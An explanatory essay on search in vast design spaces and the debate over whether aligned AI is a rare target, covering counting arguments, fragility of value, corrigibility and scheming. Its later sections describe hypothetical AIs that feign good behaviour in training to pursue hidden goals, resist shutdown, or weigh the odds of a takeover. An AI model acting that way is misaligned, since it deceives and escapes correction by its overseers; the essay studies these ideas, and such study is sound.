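# Search in vast design spaces and the argument that aligned AI is a rare target

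## What a search is and what decides whether it succeeds

A search is any process that works through a large set of possibilities to reach one that meets some requirement. Biologists describe evolution as a search among possible organisms, and engineers search among possible designs. Training an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind today's artificial intelligence (AI), is a search among possible settings of the network's internal numbers. The acceptable possibilities are usually a minute share of the whole. Some writers on the risks of AI argue that because few of the possible AI systems would be safe, developers should expect to miss them. This is a *target-rarity argument*, which infers that an outcome is unlikely because few of the possible outcomes are of that kind. However, evolution and engineering regularly reach working solutions that make up just as small a share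 of the possibilities, so rarity alone does not make failure likely.

### The parts of a search

The *search space* is the set of all candidates a search could return, such as all proteins of a given length or all settings of a neural network's parameters. The *target* is the subset of acceptable candidates. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montañez, Hayase and colleagues, 2019) adds an outside source of information, which gives the search its starting point and evaluates the candidates it tries. The part that evaluates candidates is a *checker*, which is any test of whether, or how nearly, a candidate meets the requirement. A checker can be a computer program, a laboratory assay or a person who scores candidates.

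*Density* is the share of the search space that lies in the target. Ventura and Brown give two examples in *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*. The Scrabble dictionary lists 1,340 of the 17,576 possible three-letter strings as words, a density of 7.6%, so anyone who repeatedly types three random letters will soon produce a word. For 410-page books, they estimate that the share containing only real words, in any order and even if the text makes no sense, is about 10^-655,980.

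Any density depends on a *measure*, a rule that assigns a weight to each part of the space. Counting every string equally is one measure among many. The phrase "to be or not to be that is the question" has 39 characters, nine of them spaces. If a typist strikes each of the 26 letters and the space bar equally often, the chance of producing the phrase in one attempt is one in 27^39, or about one in 6.7 × 10^55. If the typist instead strikes the space bar once in every five keystrokes, which is closer to English, and still strikes the letters equally often, the phrase becomes about 15,000 times likelier, although the set of possible strings is the same. The possible values of a continuous quantity can't be listed and counted, so "most" has no meaning there until someone chooses a measure.

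Numbers of this size are easier to handle as logarithms. Each bit halves the set of possibilities, so a target with a density of one in eight takes three bits to hit, and the 39-character phrase takes about 185. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed grading any optimising process on this scale by taking the share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved and counting the halvings needed to reach that share. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes, which is worth two bits. The figure depends on the default distribution one chooses. *Bits of selection* are the base-2 logarithm of how many times more likely a process is to hit the target than blind drawing is. William Dembski and Robert Marks, who defend intelligent design, use the same formula under the name "active information",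 as *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"* (2007) sets out, but the arithmetic does not depend on their conclusions.

Counting the candidates leaves out how they are arranged. A *fitness landscape*, an idea that goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1931, gives each candidate a score and specifies which candidates are one step apart. High-scoring candidates form peaks and low-scoring ones form valleys. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (2020) uses "smooth" only for landscapes with a single peak. On a rugged landscape, a search can get stuck on a *local peak*, a candidate that scores higher than all its immediate neighbours but not necessarily highest overall. Which candidates are one step apart depends on the searcher as much as on the problem. Yudkowsky remarks that the neighbourhood a human designer sees around a solution is quite unlike the neighbourhood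 of DNA strands open to natural selection.

### One phrase among 10^55

*Chemical space exploration* (Henault et al., 2020) uses the 39-character phrase to explain how a computer can find one item in a space far too large to list. The search is a *genetic algorithm*, a program that imitates breeding. It starts from 100 random strings, and the checker scores each one by how many characters match the phrase in the right place. The program picks two parents, favouring high scorers, cuts both at the same random point, and joins the front of one to the back of the other. About one child in five also has one character replaced at random. The 100 best strings from the old and new generations form the next round.

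The program reached the exact phrase in all ten runs, typically after about 200 generations and at most after about 300. By then it had examined roughly 10,000 to 30,000 strings. Blind drawing would take 6.7 × 10^55 attempts on average, or about 2 × 10^39 years at a billion attempts a second. Thirty thousand blind draws would account for roughly 15 bits of the search's success, and the remaining 170 bits come from the way the checker's scores steer the breeding.

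This works because most strings are partly right. Of all the possible strings, 1 − (26/27)^39, or 77%, have at least one correct character in place. On average, a hundred random strings together have the right character at 38 of the 39 positions, so the first generation already contains nearly the whole phrase, spread across different strings. Breeding combines these correct characters into one string. The top score rises by about one per generation until it reaches about 20, then rises more slowly, and the last missing character tends to come from a random replacement. Also, although the space is very large, any string can be turned into any other by changing at most 39 characters.

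Henault et al. then made the checker coarser. When the score rose only with every two additional correct characters, none of ten runs found the phrase within 1,000 generations. When it rose only with every five, the search stalled at 15 correct characters. The density of the target was the same throughout. If the checker gives no credit for partly correct phrases, the program has no basis for choosing which strings to breed, and its chance of finding the phrase in 30,000 strings is about one in 2 × 10^51. *Searching the Landscape of Flux Vacua with Genetic Algorithms* (2019), a paper on string theory, makes the general point that a genetic algorithm performs no better than a random scan on "needle-in-a-haystack" problems, where all wrong answers are equally bad.

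Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, made the same comparison decades earlier in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), using a safe whose lock has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the burglar would need about 500.

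Both examples have a serious weakness, which is that the checker contains the answer from the start. The lock contains its combination, and the program scores each string by comparing it with the phrase, so it discovers nothing new. In real problems, the answer is seldom known in advance. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more offspring, whatever they look like, and Henault et al. later search for molecules using a checker that calculates how each one absorbs light. These checkers test for a property without containing a design that has it. Whether their scores rise step by step on the way to the target depends on the problem, though the phrase example assumes that they do.

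### What decides success

When a search draws candidates blindly, the chance of success on each draw equals the density of good candidates. Ventura and Brown conclude from the low density of good books, and of good artefacts generally, that searching for them directly is infeasible in all but simple domains. They treat density as the chance that a randomly chosen search strategy would succeed. But people do not choose strategies at random, and mathematical results about search in general do not rule out success by a method that suits its problem. Ventura and Brown themselves acknowledge that language models, which extend a text piece by piece according to learned probabilities, are surprisingly good at producing coherent English.

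A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* gave an example in which the task with far fewer solutions is the easier one. A program has to output ten million bits. If no two neighbouring bits may differ, only two outputs qualify, all zeros and all ones. If the bits must make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file, vastly more outputs qualify. Yet the first task takes a few lines of code, while the second is hard. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for someone trying random outputs against a checker they could not see inside. He is correct, but this means that measuring difficulty in bits describes only a searcher who knows nothing about the problem and learns nothing from failure.

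For every other searcher, it matters whether better candidates lie near good ones. *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search* points out that a program that keeps the current best strings and varies them relies on this. If the next improvement lay closer to mediocre strings than to the best ones, searching around the best would be wasted effort. Researchers can estimate how far a landscape meets this condition by checking how closely scores track distance from the optimum. Even so, the string-theory paper concedes that you find out whether a search method is viable by trying it.

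The starting point matters too. A random string has one or two correct characters, and a search that began with 30 would start with most of the work done. If none of the hundred starting strings had a "q" in the right place, recombination could not supply one, and a random replacement would have to produce it. Henault et al. likewise found that their molecular searches succeeded less often when fragments of the target were missing from the initial set. Simon counts previous experience, along with feedback, as a source of selectivity, because someone who has solved a similar problem tries the old path first and may hardly need to search.

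Finally, the checker has to measure what the searcher wants. Suppose the programmers mistype the last word of the stored phrase as "qeustion". The genetic algorithm will find the misspelled phrase as quickly and reliably as it would have found the correct one, and a more powerful search would only find it sooner. The landscape is as smooth as before, and the process still delivers the full 185 bits of selection, but towards the wrong string.

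### Neural networks and alignment

A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is called its *weight*. Training starts from some setting of the weights, often a random one. The network processes examples, and a formula turns its errors into a single number, the *loss*. For each weight, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and the list of these rates is the *gradient*. *Gradient descent* repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, using the rule w → w − η × ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is the step size. Suppose a network with a single weight w has to turn the number 2 into 6, and its loss is (2w − 6)². At w = 1 the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. A step of size 0.05 raises w to 1.8 and cuts the loss to 5.76, and further steps bring w close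 to 3. Large networks adjust billions of weights at once in the same way. In this search, the space is the set of all weight settings and the loss is the checker, with low values good. Gradient descent moves a single candidate through the space, whereas the genetic algorithm keeps a hundred. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers of general-purpose systems first train a network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, then refine it in a second stage, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer. The second stage therefore starts from the weights produced by the first, which are far from random.

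*Alignment* means that an AI system's behaviour accords with what people intend and value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities "in ways that conflict with human intentions, values, or norms". Context determines whether the people in question are developers, users or society as a whole. A very capable system can still be badly misaligned. As a target for search, alignment is the set of weight settings that give acceptable behaviour in use, including in situations that never came up in training. Nobody can write down that set the way Henault et al. could write down their phrase, so developers use checkers that stand in for it. This approach can fail in at least two ways. In *goal misspecification*, the objective that developers specify is an imperfect proxy for the one they have in mind, much like the mistyped phrase. In *goal misgeneralisation*,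 the system learns a goal that fits its training data but carries over wrongly to new data. This can happen even if the checker marked every example correctly, because more than one goal can fit the same examples.

Nearly all random settings of a large network's weights produce gibberish. Competent systems are therefore a very rare target, yet training routinely reaches them. Given where developers start and the checkers they have, does the same search also reach aligned systems, or does it lead to other systems that score just as well?

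## The arguments that a safe advanced AI is a rare target

Since 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued in a series of texts that safe advanced AI systems are a tiny part of what people could build. Depending on the text, he counts minds, futures or goals, but his conclusions are similar. Rarity in one of these spaces doesn't by itself imply rarity in another. He also says more in some texts than in others about the search, meaning how developers would end up with one candidate rather than another.

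### Minds, futures and goals

In his 2008 essay on the design space of minds, Yudkowsky calls the question of what AIs will be like a trick question. He argues that humans form a natural class because they share a brain architecture, whereas "AI" covers nearly everything else that could count as a mind. His diagram shows all of humanity as a dot inside a far larger region. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges quotes the passage where Yudkowsky makes the counting argument. Among minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, a claim that all of them do something has 2^1,000,000,000,000 chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them does has as many chances to be true.

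These are counts of bit strings, very few of which would run as minds, and the "chances" are not independent. For example, no program of any length can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, so considering more programs doesn't make an exception any likelier. Yudkowsky allows for this by limiting himself to logically consistent properties. Within that limit, he argues well against claims about what "any AI would" do, and for the possibility of dangerous minds. But he doesn't say how likely each string is, so the counts can't tell us the probability of getting any particular kind of mind.

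Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) mainly argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. One step of the argument is about how most possible *expected utility maximisers* would behave. These are agents that give every outcome a number, its utility, and take the action with the highest average utility, weighting outcomes by their probability. Yudkowsky writes that the "vast majority" of them would explore only as long as exploring was useful, then keep repeating the best thing they had found. In the comments, readers objected that "vast majority" needs a measure over possible minds. One wanted to weight minds by success, so that if two equally probable mutations compete and one dies out, the survivor counts for far more.

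The shortest version of the argument is in a comment that appears to be Yudkowsky's own. It compares making the argument to explaining why a randomly chosen lottery ticket won't win, and gives the reason as "big space, small target, poor aim". The sizes of the space and the target determine the fraction of the space that the target occupies, but counting possible designs can't establish that the search is poorly aimed.

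The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, applied the argument to goals. According to MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), a superintelligence "with a randomly generated utility function" would do nothing that people see as worthwhile, because such a function is unlikely to match human preferences by accident. MIRI supports this with the premise that human values have high *Kolmogorov complexity*, meaning that even the shortest program that outputs them is long. In a passage that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky imagines a 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness. That is 8,000 bits, so random bits would match it about once in 10^2,408 attempts. By comparison, the 39-character phrase in the previous section took 185 bits. The arithmetic is correct, but no developer chooses an AI's goals by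 generating random bits. The calculation also counts only one exact specification as a hit, although any other goals that people could live with would make the target larger.

A reader of *Value is Fragile* doubted that a target is hard to recover just because its description is long. The reader's example was Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which judged positions with a function of about 8,000 parts. Someone who lost all the parts but knew that the aim was to win at chess could rebuild a function that worked. Another reader replied that this is true only if winning is what matters. If Deep Blue had valued the 8,000 parts for their own sake, a rebuilt version would have lost everything the original cared about, even if it won more games, and human values may be like that.

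Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, will kill everyone. By now his argument is about the goals that training fails to rule out. If a system has wrong beliefs, it makes wrong predictions, and reality "hits back". But the choice of utility function has "unbounded degrees of freedom", a phrase Carlsmith quotes, because nothing corrects a system that behaves well on the tested cases and badly elsewhere. Yudkowsky also counts more outcomes as successes than he once did. In 2009, he counted a future that lacked only the human dislike of repetition as a failure. In 2022, he says he is not asking for exact human values. He would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and says that if anyone at all survives, "you solved alignment".

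In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the case for a general audience. They write, as Gyges quotes them, that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however developers train it. They argue that training produces a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high scores, and that these drives lead to different results once the system becomes more powerful. They add that even an AI that kept humans around would probably change them, as humans turned wolves into dogs, because it would not prefer people as they are to everything else it could make.

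The book also argues that an AI with many preferences is likely to have at least one that is open-ended, meaning the AI could always satisfy it a little more by using more matter and energy. If an AI had 50 drives, each with an independent 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one would be 92%. In an essay on the book, Carlsmith accepts that AIs may well have alien motives but finds little argument for the assumption that they would have many different ones. An AI might instead care about a single thing, such as some odd version of the reward it received in training.

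### Possible, easy to build and likely

All of these arguments assume that great intelligence doesn't bring good goals with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea the *orthogonality thesis* in 2012. He defined it as the claim that, in principle, an agent of almost any degree of intelligence could have almost any ultimate aim. Gyges, a severe critic of the wider argument, calls this version roughly correct.

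Yudkowsky distinguishes weak and strong forms of the orthogonality thesis. The weak form is that some possible agent pursues paperclips with great intelligence, since making them is an achievable goal. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated, so building it is no harder than the goal itself requires. Defenders of the strong form assume a designer who understands intelligence deeply and builds a mind from scratch. Even they find some cases doubtful, such as the goal of filling the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is a prime number. The false belief might spread through the agent's arithmetic and cause far more trouble than the goal's short description suggests.

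Both theses leave open which goals a real project would produce. Even if any goal is possible, it doesn't follow that a project would produce a random one. The strong thesis is even somewhat reassuring, since it applies to good goals as much as to bad ones. If an agent is only as hard to build as its goal is complex, a friendly superintelligence takes a finite amount of extra work, in proportion to the complexity of human values. MIRI drew this conclusion in 2013, describing the extra difficulty as large but bounded.

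Moving from "possible" to "likely" requires an account of how AI systems get their goals. The next section covers two well-known attempts, the counting argument for scheming and the theorems about power-seeking.

### The comparison with creationist arguments

Gyges thinks that the case for doom has the same form as a familiar creationist argument against evolution. The creationist counts the possible amino-acid sequences of a protein, observes that a minute fraction of them function, and concludes that no unguided process could have found one. Creationists give odds such as one in 10^77 or one in 10^150. Even if such figures are right (a later section covers the measurements), the conclusion doesn't follow, because selection keeps the random mutations that work, much as the genetic algorithm kept its best strings. Working proteins also resemble other working proteins. The ones behind red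 and green colour vision are about 96% alike, so the green one is fairly easy to reach from the red one, though very improbable from scratch.

As Gyges reads it, the argument about AI replaces "a protein that works" with "an AI that does not kill everyone" and makes the same two assumptions, that the space is vast and that developers draw from it more or less at random. In practice, developers start from systems they already have and can study, and optimise towards targets that come from human data and human concerns. Gyges concludes that we should ask which minds can be reached from where we are now. He doesn't claim that AI is safe, and grants that an AI could easily be as different from us as we are from crabs.

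The charge fits the passage about a randomly generated utility function very well, but it fits the rest of Yudkowsky's writing less well. Gyges argues that "vanishingly unlikely" makes sense only as a comparison between the sizes of two spaces. But people also use the phrase for anything they think almost certain not to happen, and the book supports it with a story about training. In another comment under *Value is Fragile*, the commenter, again apparently Yudkowsky, gives different odds for different origins. He rates an evolved alien species as highly likely to have something like pleasure and pain, moderately likely to have something like human boredom, and unlikely to have a sense of humour. For a paperclip maximiser that arose from self-improving code or a bungled design, his ratings for the same three traits are medium, low and low. A uniform draw from the space of minds would give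 the same odds whatever the origin.

*AGI Ruin* is even harder to read as a pure counting argument. Yudkowsky writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The textbook would help people find an aligned system without changing how rare such systems are among possible designs. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* likewise describes the expectation of ruin as a judgement based on many lines of evidence rather than a single deductive argument.

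The better reply to Gyges is that selection in AI training is real but weak where it matters. A protein that stops working costs its owner offspring, so evolution tests for the very property whose rarity impresses the creationist. Developers can score what a system does in training. They can't safely score what it would do once it had the power to overcome them, so training puts no direct pressure on that behaviour. (Yudkowsky adds that they would get only one try at it.)

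The phrase from the previous section shows how much room this leaves. Suppose the checker reads only the first 30 characters, "to be or not to be that is the". The genetic algorithm will get those right, which accounts for about 143 of the 185 bits. The last nine characters can be anything, so 27^9 phrases, or 7.6 trillion, tie for the top score, and only one of them ends as intended. The counting argument looks sound again for those nine characters, provided nothing else favours one ending over another. But a person who knows English would supply "question" without a checker. Gyges points out that current AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which in effect suggests that training supplies something like a knowledge of English for the part nobody scores. Yudkowsky's appeal to "unbounded degrees of freedom" amounts to denying this. Gyges calls that a better argument but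 still a counting argument, which seems right, though the count now covers only what selection has left open.

### How exact the goals must be

How hard it is to build a safe advanced AI depends largely on how far its goals could stray from human values before the result became unacceptable. MIRI argued in 2013 that getting a goal system 90% right does not give 90% of the value, just as dialling nine out of ten digits correctly does not reach someone 90% similar to the person you wanted. *Value is Fragile* gives the main examples. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay one perfect experience until the end of time. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery or friendship, but did not care whether the discovery or friendship was real, would fill the future with delusions. A mind that valued discoveries but not conscious experience might make them with nobody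 there to enjoy them.

The telephone comparison describes how the outcome depends on the goal, which makes the target small, but not how the goal is searched for. As with the 39-character phrase, that search is blind only if the checker also gives no credit for nine correct digits out of ten.

Carlsmith considers *extremal Goodhart* the closest thing to a formal argument for expecting fragility in general, beyond a few examples. It is a variant of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Among familiar options, a slightly wrong utility function rises and falls with the true one, so choosing by the wrong one does little harm. A very powerful optimiser searches a far larger space, where the two are no longer correlated. The highest possible score on the wrong function then gives no information about an option's true value, so one should expect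 the option to be worth about as much as a random arrangement of matter, which to most people is worth nothing.

For example, suppose the true value of an amount x is x − x²/20, but an agent maximizes x instead. If the agent can't go beyond x = 2, it chooses 2, as it would under the true function, and the two functions give similar values there, 1.8 and 2. If it can go up to 100, it chooses 100, where the true value is −400. Carlsmith borrows an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but beyond that the lines end on opposite sides of the map.

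The example also shows that "slightly wrong" is ambiguous. Suppose the wrong function v differs from the true function u by at most ε everywhere. Let x′ be the option that maximises v and x* the one that maximises u. Then u(x′) ≥ v(x′) − ε ≥ v(x*) − ε ≥ u(x*) − 2ε, so even perfect optimisation of the wrong function loses at most 2ε. Extremal Goodhart therefore requires a function that is close to the truth on familiar cases but far from it on some others. Whether learned goals are like that depends on how they generalise, which can't be worked out by arithmetic alone.

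Carlsmith also asks what the argument implies about people. As usually stated, it sets no minimum on how much values must differ for the result to be ruinous. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, agree on many everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering. But taken to the extreme, classical utilitarianism favors a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarianism favors an empty one. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with the repetitive or illusory futures that Yudkowsky regards as worthless. If the argument holds for differences of any size, then almost everyone's ideal future is worthless to almost everyone else. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as a refutation, since AIs may differ from humans far more than humans differ from each other. But someone who trusts other people with the future needs a reason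 why the argument doesn't apply to those people.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, doubts that value is so fragile. The usual examples imagine a person writing down a definition of a good future and leaving something out. Grace suggests that a system that learned what human flourishing looks like from many examples would come much closer, just as a learned model of faces seldom omits the nostrils, which a hand-written description might. She also thinks that everything would be lost only if an AI took over suddenly and kept its values for ever. If AI instead becomes a large part of the world's systems and people can still modify it, the outcome depends on whether they correct its errors faster than its influence grows. A commenter objected to the comparison with faces, arguing that a maximiser would look for bugs in its learned model and exploit them. A model can recognise faces in photographs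 very well and still give its highest score to an unrecognisable image.

Alex Turner, another AI researcher, reviewed the debate that Grace started and concluded that people were arguing about different propositions. He defines fragility as how much a certain kind of change in the starting point of a process alters the value of the result, which depends on both the kind of change and the process. For example, an expected utility maximiser with a flawed goal may do terrible damage, while a *quantiliser*, which picks at random from, say, the best 1% of ordinary options, may do little damage with the same goal.

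John Wentworth, who also works on AI alignment, replied that one can set much of the process aside and ask which errors count as small. Near the best possible state w*, the value of a state w is roughly u(w*) + ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*), where H is the matrix of second derivatives. If the value is 100 − 50a² − 0.5b², where a and b are errors in two features of the world, an error of one unit in a lowers the value by 50, while the same error in b lowers it by 0.5. Value is then much more fragile to errors in a than in b, so it matters which kind of error an AI's learned goals would contain. Wentworth warned that the model has many problems. No one in this exchange measured anything, and Carlsmith describes the existing arguments for fragility as fairly undeveloped.

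The recent case for doom depends less on fragility than the early one did. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the 2025 book doesn't emphasize fragility much, because current methods are too crude to produce a near miss. Yudkowsky expects a goal that is partly right on the training cases but whose maximum is far from where developers hoped.

### Why a bad goal is not yet a takeover

Fragility concerns how good the future would be if an AI with slightly wrong goals ran it. Whether the AI would try to take control is a separate question, though Carlsmith argues that people often confuse the two. According to the classic argument, an AI seeks power because power helps with nearly any long-term aim. That reasoning applies equally to an AI whose long-term values are exactly right. If such an AI could take over easily, it would have a reason to do so, and people might like the result. An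 AI with imperfect values would not necessarily attempt a takeover.

In Carlsmith's scheme, the AI's choice depends on how satisfied it is with the best option that leaves humans in control, how much it dislikes the acts a takeover would involve, how much it fears failure, and how much it wants the power. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and a future under human control at 99. Ignoring any dislike of the acts themselves, it gains from an attempt only if its chance of success exceeds 99%. If it values the human future at 5, it breaks even at a 5% chance. Fragility therefore matters in a different way, because an AI with odd values might find a future designed by humans as worthless as humans would find its own. But even the AI that values the human future at 99 has something to gain when takeover is nearly certain to succeed.

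Carlsmith faults Yudkowsky and Soares for assuming that an AI could take over with almost no effort or risk, so that a single ambitious drive would be enough to make it try. If there are real limits on what an AI can do, its other motives may outweigh that drive. His argument concerns AIs of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research. He concedes much more to Yudkowsky and Soares about an AI that no one could stop.

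### Proposals that would enlarge the target

MIRI had its own proposal for tolerating error, called *indirect normativity*. Instead of writing down good goals, programmers would have the AI work out what people would want if they knew more and understood themselves better. MIRI hoped that if two projects both did this correctly, the results would be about equally good even if one project's researchers were 20% kinder. The proposal then depends entirely on specifying the procedure, and MIRI admitted that no one could describe how to do it even with infinite computing power.

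Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote his essay, would rather build AIs that follow instructions and reject options for going rogue than AIs that optimise the future, and he thinks their motives need not be human-like. An AI might, for example, care about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. If schmonesty still rules out the lies a takeover would need, the difference may never matter. Two honest people also disagree about strange hypothetical cases, yet we can trust both of them in ordinary life. Carlsmith compares this to a network that reliably labels new photographs of cats, although the image that best fits its concept of a cat might look nothing like one. Rejecting bad actions is more like labelling photographs than searching for the best-fitting image, so small errors should do less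 harm. He notes that nobody has given an argument for the fragility of this kind of motive comparable to the one for the fragility of value.

The main objection is what writers on alignment call the *nearest unblocked neighbour* problem. An AI that pursues a long-term goal under a rule against lying has a reason to look for a way to gain power without doing anything it counts as lying. The more routes to power it has, the more likely it is that one breaks none of its rules, even if those rules match human morality perfectly. Carlsmith's answer is to restrict the AI's options as well as its motives, but he still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien drives to restrain AIs smarter than humans.

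An AI is *corrigible* if it accepts correction, including being switched off or having its values changed. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued in 2017 that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that an AI could start from a wide range of points and still move towards acceptable behaviour. Suppose an AI is trying to do what its overseers want but is somewhat wrong about what that is. Its overseers want it to have a more accurate idea, so even this flawed AI will tend to help them find its errors and will try to make any successor more corrigible than itself. If each round of correction halves the error, an AI that starts 20% off is about 0.6% off after five rounds. Developers would then only have to build an AI that starts somewhere in the basin, which is a far larger target than the set of AIs with exactly the right values.

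But if each round makes the error a tenth larger, the same AI is 32% off after five rounds. Yudkowsky expects the error to grow, because he thinks corrigibility is unnatural for a capable mind. An AI can't achieve its goal once someone has switched it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to resist shutdown. Carlsmith also takes seriously the worry that intelligent agents strongly tend to pursue their own ends. Correction also depends on the AI's willingness to accept it. If training fails to produce that willingness, the AI has no motive to help fix the problem. No one has measured how wide the basin is, or shown that a system trained by current methods would start inside it.

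Wentworth's hypothesis of *natural abstractions* is that much of the world can be summarized simply, and that very different learners, human or artificial, will arrive at roughly the same summaries. A box of gas, for example, contains an enormous number of molecules, but almost everything that matters about it from across the room comes down to a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. If human values, or corrigibility, are among these shared summaries, a network that has learned to predict the world already contains the concept, and training only needs to pick it out. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits, compared with 8,000 for writing out Yudkowsky's imagined specification of happiness. Shared concepts would also reduce a source of fragility that Wentworth had warned about earlier, which is that two goals that look close together to a human may be far apart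 in a network's own terms.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard once proposed building AI that learns to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* defends his prediction that such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard had replied that a superintelligence would not mistake these for happy people. He is surely right that it could tell the difference, but the difficulty is that an AI can understand a concept without caring about it. Carlsmith grants this but still finds it encouraging that AIs acquire human concepts early. Natural selection could not have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because until recently humans had no concept of it, whereas a language model probably has a concept of honesty long before developers try to make it honest.

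Training labels can still lead a model to learn the wrong concept. Suppose that human raters label pictures of people as happy or unhappy and get one in a hundred wrong. The concept "happy" fits 99% of their labels, while the concept "what the raters would label as happy" fits all of them. Both may be natural abstractions, and training that rewarded only how well a concept fits the labels would favour the second.

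## Whether counting possible AIs says anything about which one training produces

Several goals can fit the same training data, and people sometimes guess which one a network will acquire by counting them. The best-known argument of this kind concerns *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well in training as a means to a hidden goal. For example, an AI that wanted to cover the Earth in bridges might answer every test question helpfully because it expected developers to retrain it otherwise. Carlsmith examines the argument at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023), and thinks some version of it underlies most other arguments for expecting scheming.

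### The strict and hazy arguments

Carlsmith starts with the kinds of AI that would earn high reward. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an *episode*, the stretch of activity scored in training. A model might score well because it values gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. Each of these reasons requires a fairly specific goal. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, provided it sees that earning reward now will help it later. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers among the high scorers and, other things equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the *strict counting argument*.

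The argument is better than one based on all possible minds, because it includes only the AIs that remain after training eliminates the low scorers. But Carlsmith doesn't accept its last step, which treats training as a uniform draw from the high scorers. He compares it to guessing where a man called Bob went for dinner. Even if Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, the odds that he ate Chinese are not ten to one, because he may prefer Mexican food. The number of restaurants still matters a little, since a cuisine with more restaurants is more likely to include a very good one.

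Selection can also overturn a large count quickly. Carlsmith uses a made-up ratio of 2^100 schemer-like goals to each goal of any other kind, and supposes that each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred steps would then cancel the ratio, and training a very large network may take more than a million. But the steps help only if something in training pushes against scheming. The extra reasoning that scheming requires might do this. Carlsmith points out that a schemer has to do reasoning that other models don't, such as deciding to play along with training. If that uses up time or capacity the model needs for its task, it will score slightly worse than a model that just does the task.

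Carlsmith himself relies on a looser version, the *hazy counting argument*. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to be a schemer and still get high reward, so unless we have good reason to think training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this is unprincipled, but the number of goals that would lead to scheming gives some reason to take it seriously. Nobody worries that a model is behaving well to get its developers a pay rise, because only one peculiar goal would lead to that. In *Summing up Scheming AIs section 5*, he asks why anyone would assume that training had produced a non-schemer. But he also finds "it scores well because it wants power later" a very specific story to tell about any actual model. Weighing both considerations, he puts the chance of scheming at roughly 25% for models that pursue goals and understand their own situation.

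### A network that learned to add

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies the same reasoning to whether neural networks generalise or overfit, a question that experiments have already answered. A network *generalises* if it does well on examples it never saw in training, and *overfits* if it does well only on those it saw. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new examples, so there are more ways to overfit. On this reasoning, we should expect networks to overfit.

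Belrose and Pope use the example of a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, which makes 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions, or about 10^430,100,828. The network was trained on 992 sums and generalised to new ones. About 10^430,096,561 of the possible functions get all 992 training sums right. A function drawn uniformly from that set would answer about one new sum in 20,000 correctly. Belrose and Pope found the chance that it would get more than half of the new sums right too small for standard software to compute, but using logarithms gives roughly one in 10^185,000,000.

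Writing down one of these functions in full takes about 1.43 billion bits, and the training sums fix only about 14,000 of those bits. What the network does on new sums comes from its *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Larger networks can represent more functions, yet they usually generalise even better. Networks generalise even though bad solutions exist, and researchers have deliberately produced networks that fit the training data and fail on everything else (a later section covers how common such networks are).

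The parody shows that training is nothing like a uniform draw from the functions that fit the data, which defeats the strict argument. Belrose and Pope think it also defeats the hazy argument, since there seem to be "lots of ways" to overfit too. Carlsmith replied that someone who knew nothing about neural networks would have been right to take overfitting seriously, and that learning otherwise tells us little about scheming. If we learn that Bob played golf last week, although his city has ten cinemas for every golf course, we know that he likes golf but almost nothing about what he likes to eat. To apply the lesson of overfitting to scheming, one has to name the property that training favours and show that schemers lack it. Consistent behaviour on new data is not enough to rule out schemers, because a schemer pursues the same goal throughout.

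Other readers pointed out that networks generalise well partly because people have worked hard to make them do so. When a network generalises badly, its developers notice, guess what is missing from the data and add it. They can correct scheming this way only if they can detect it.

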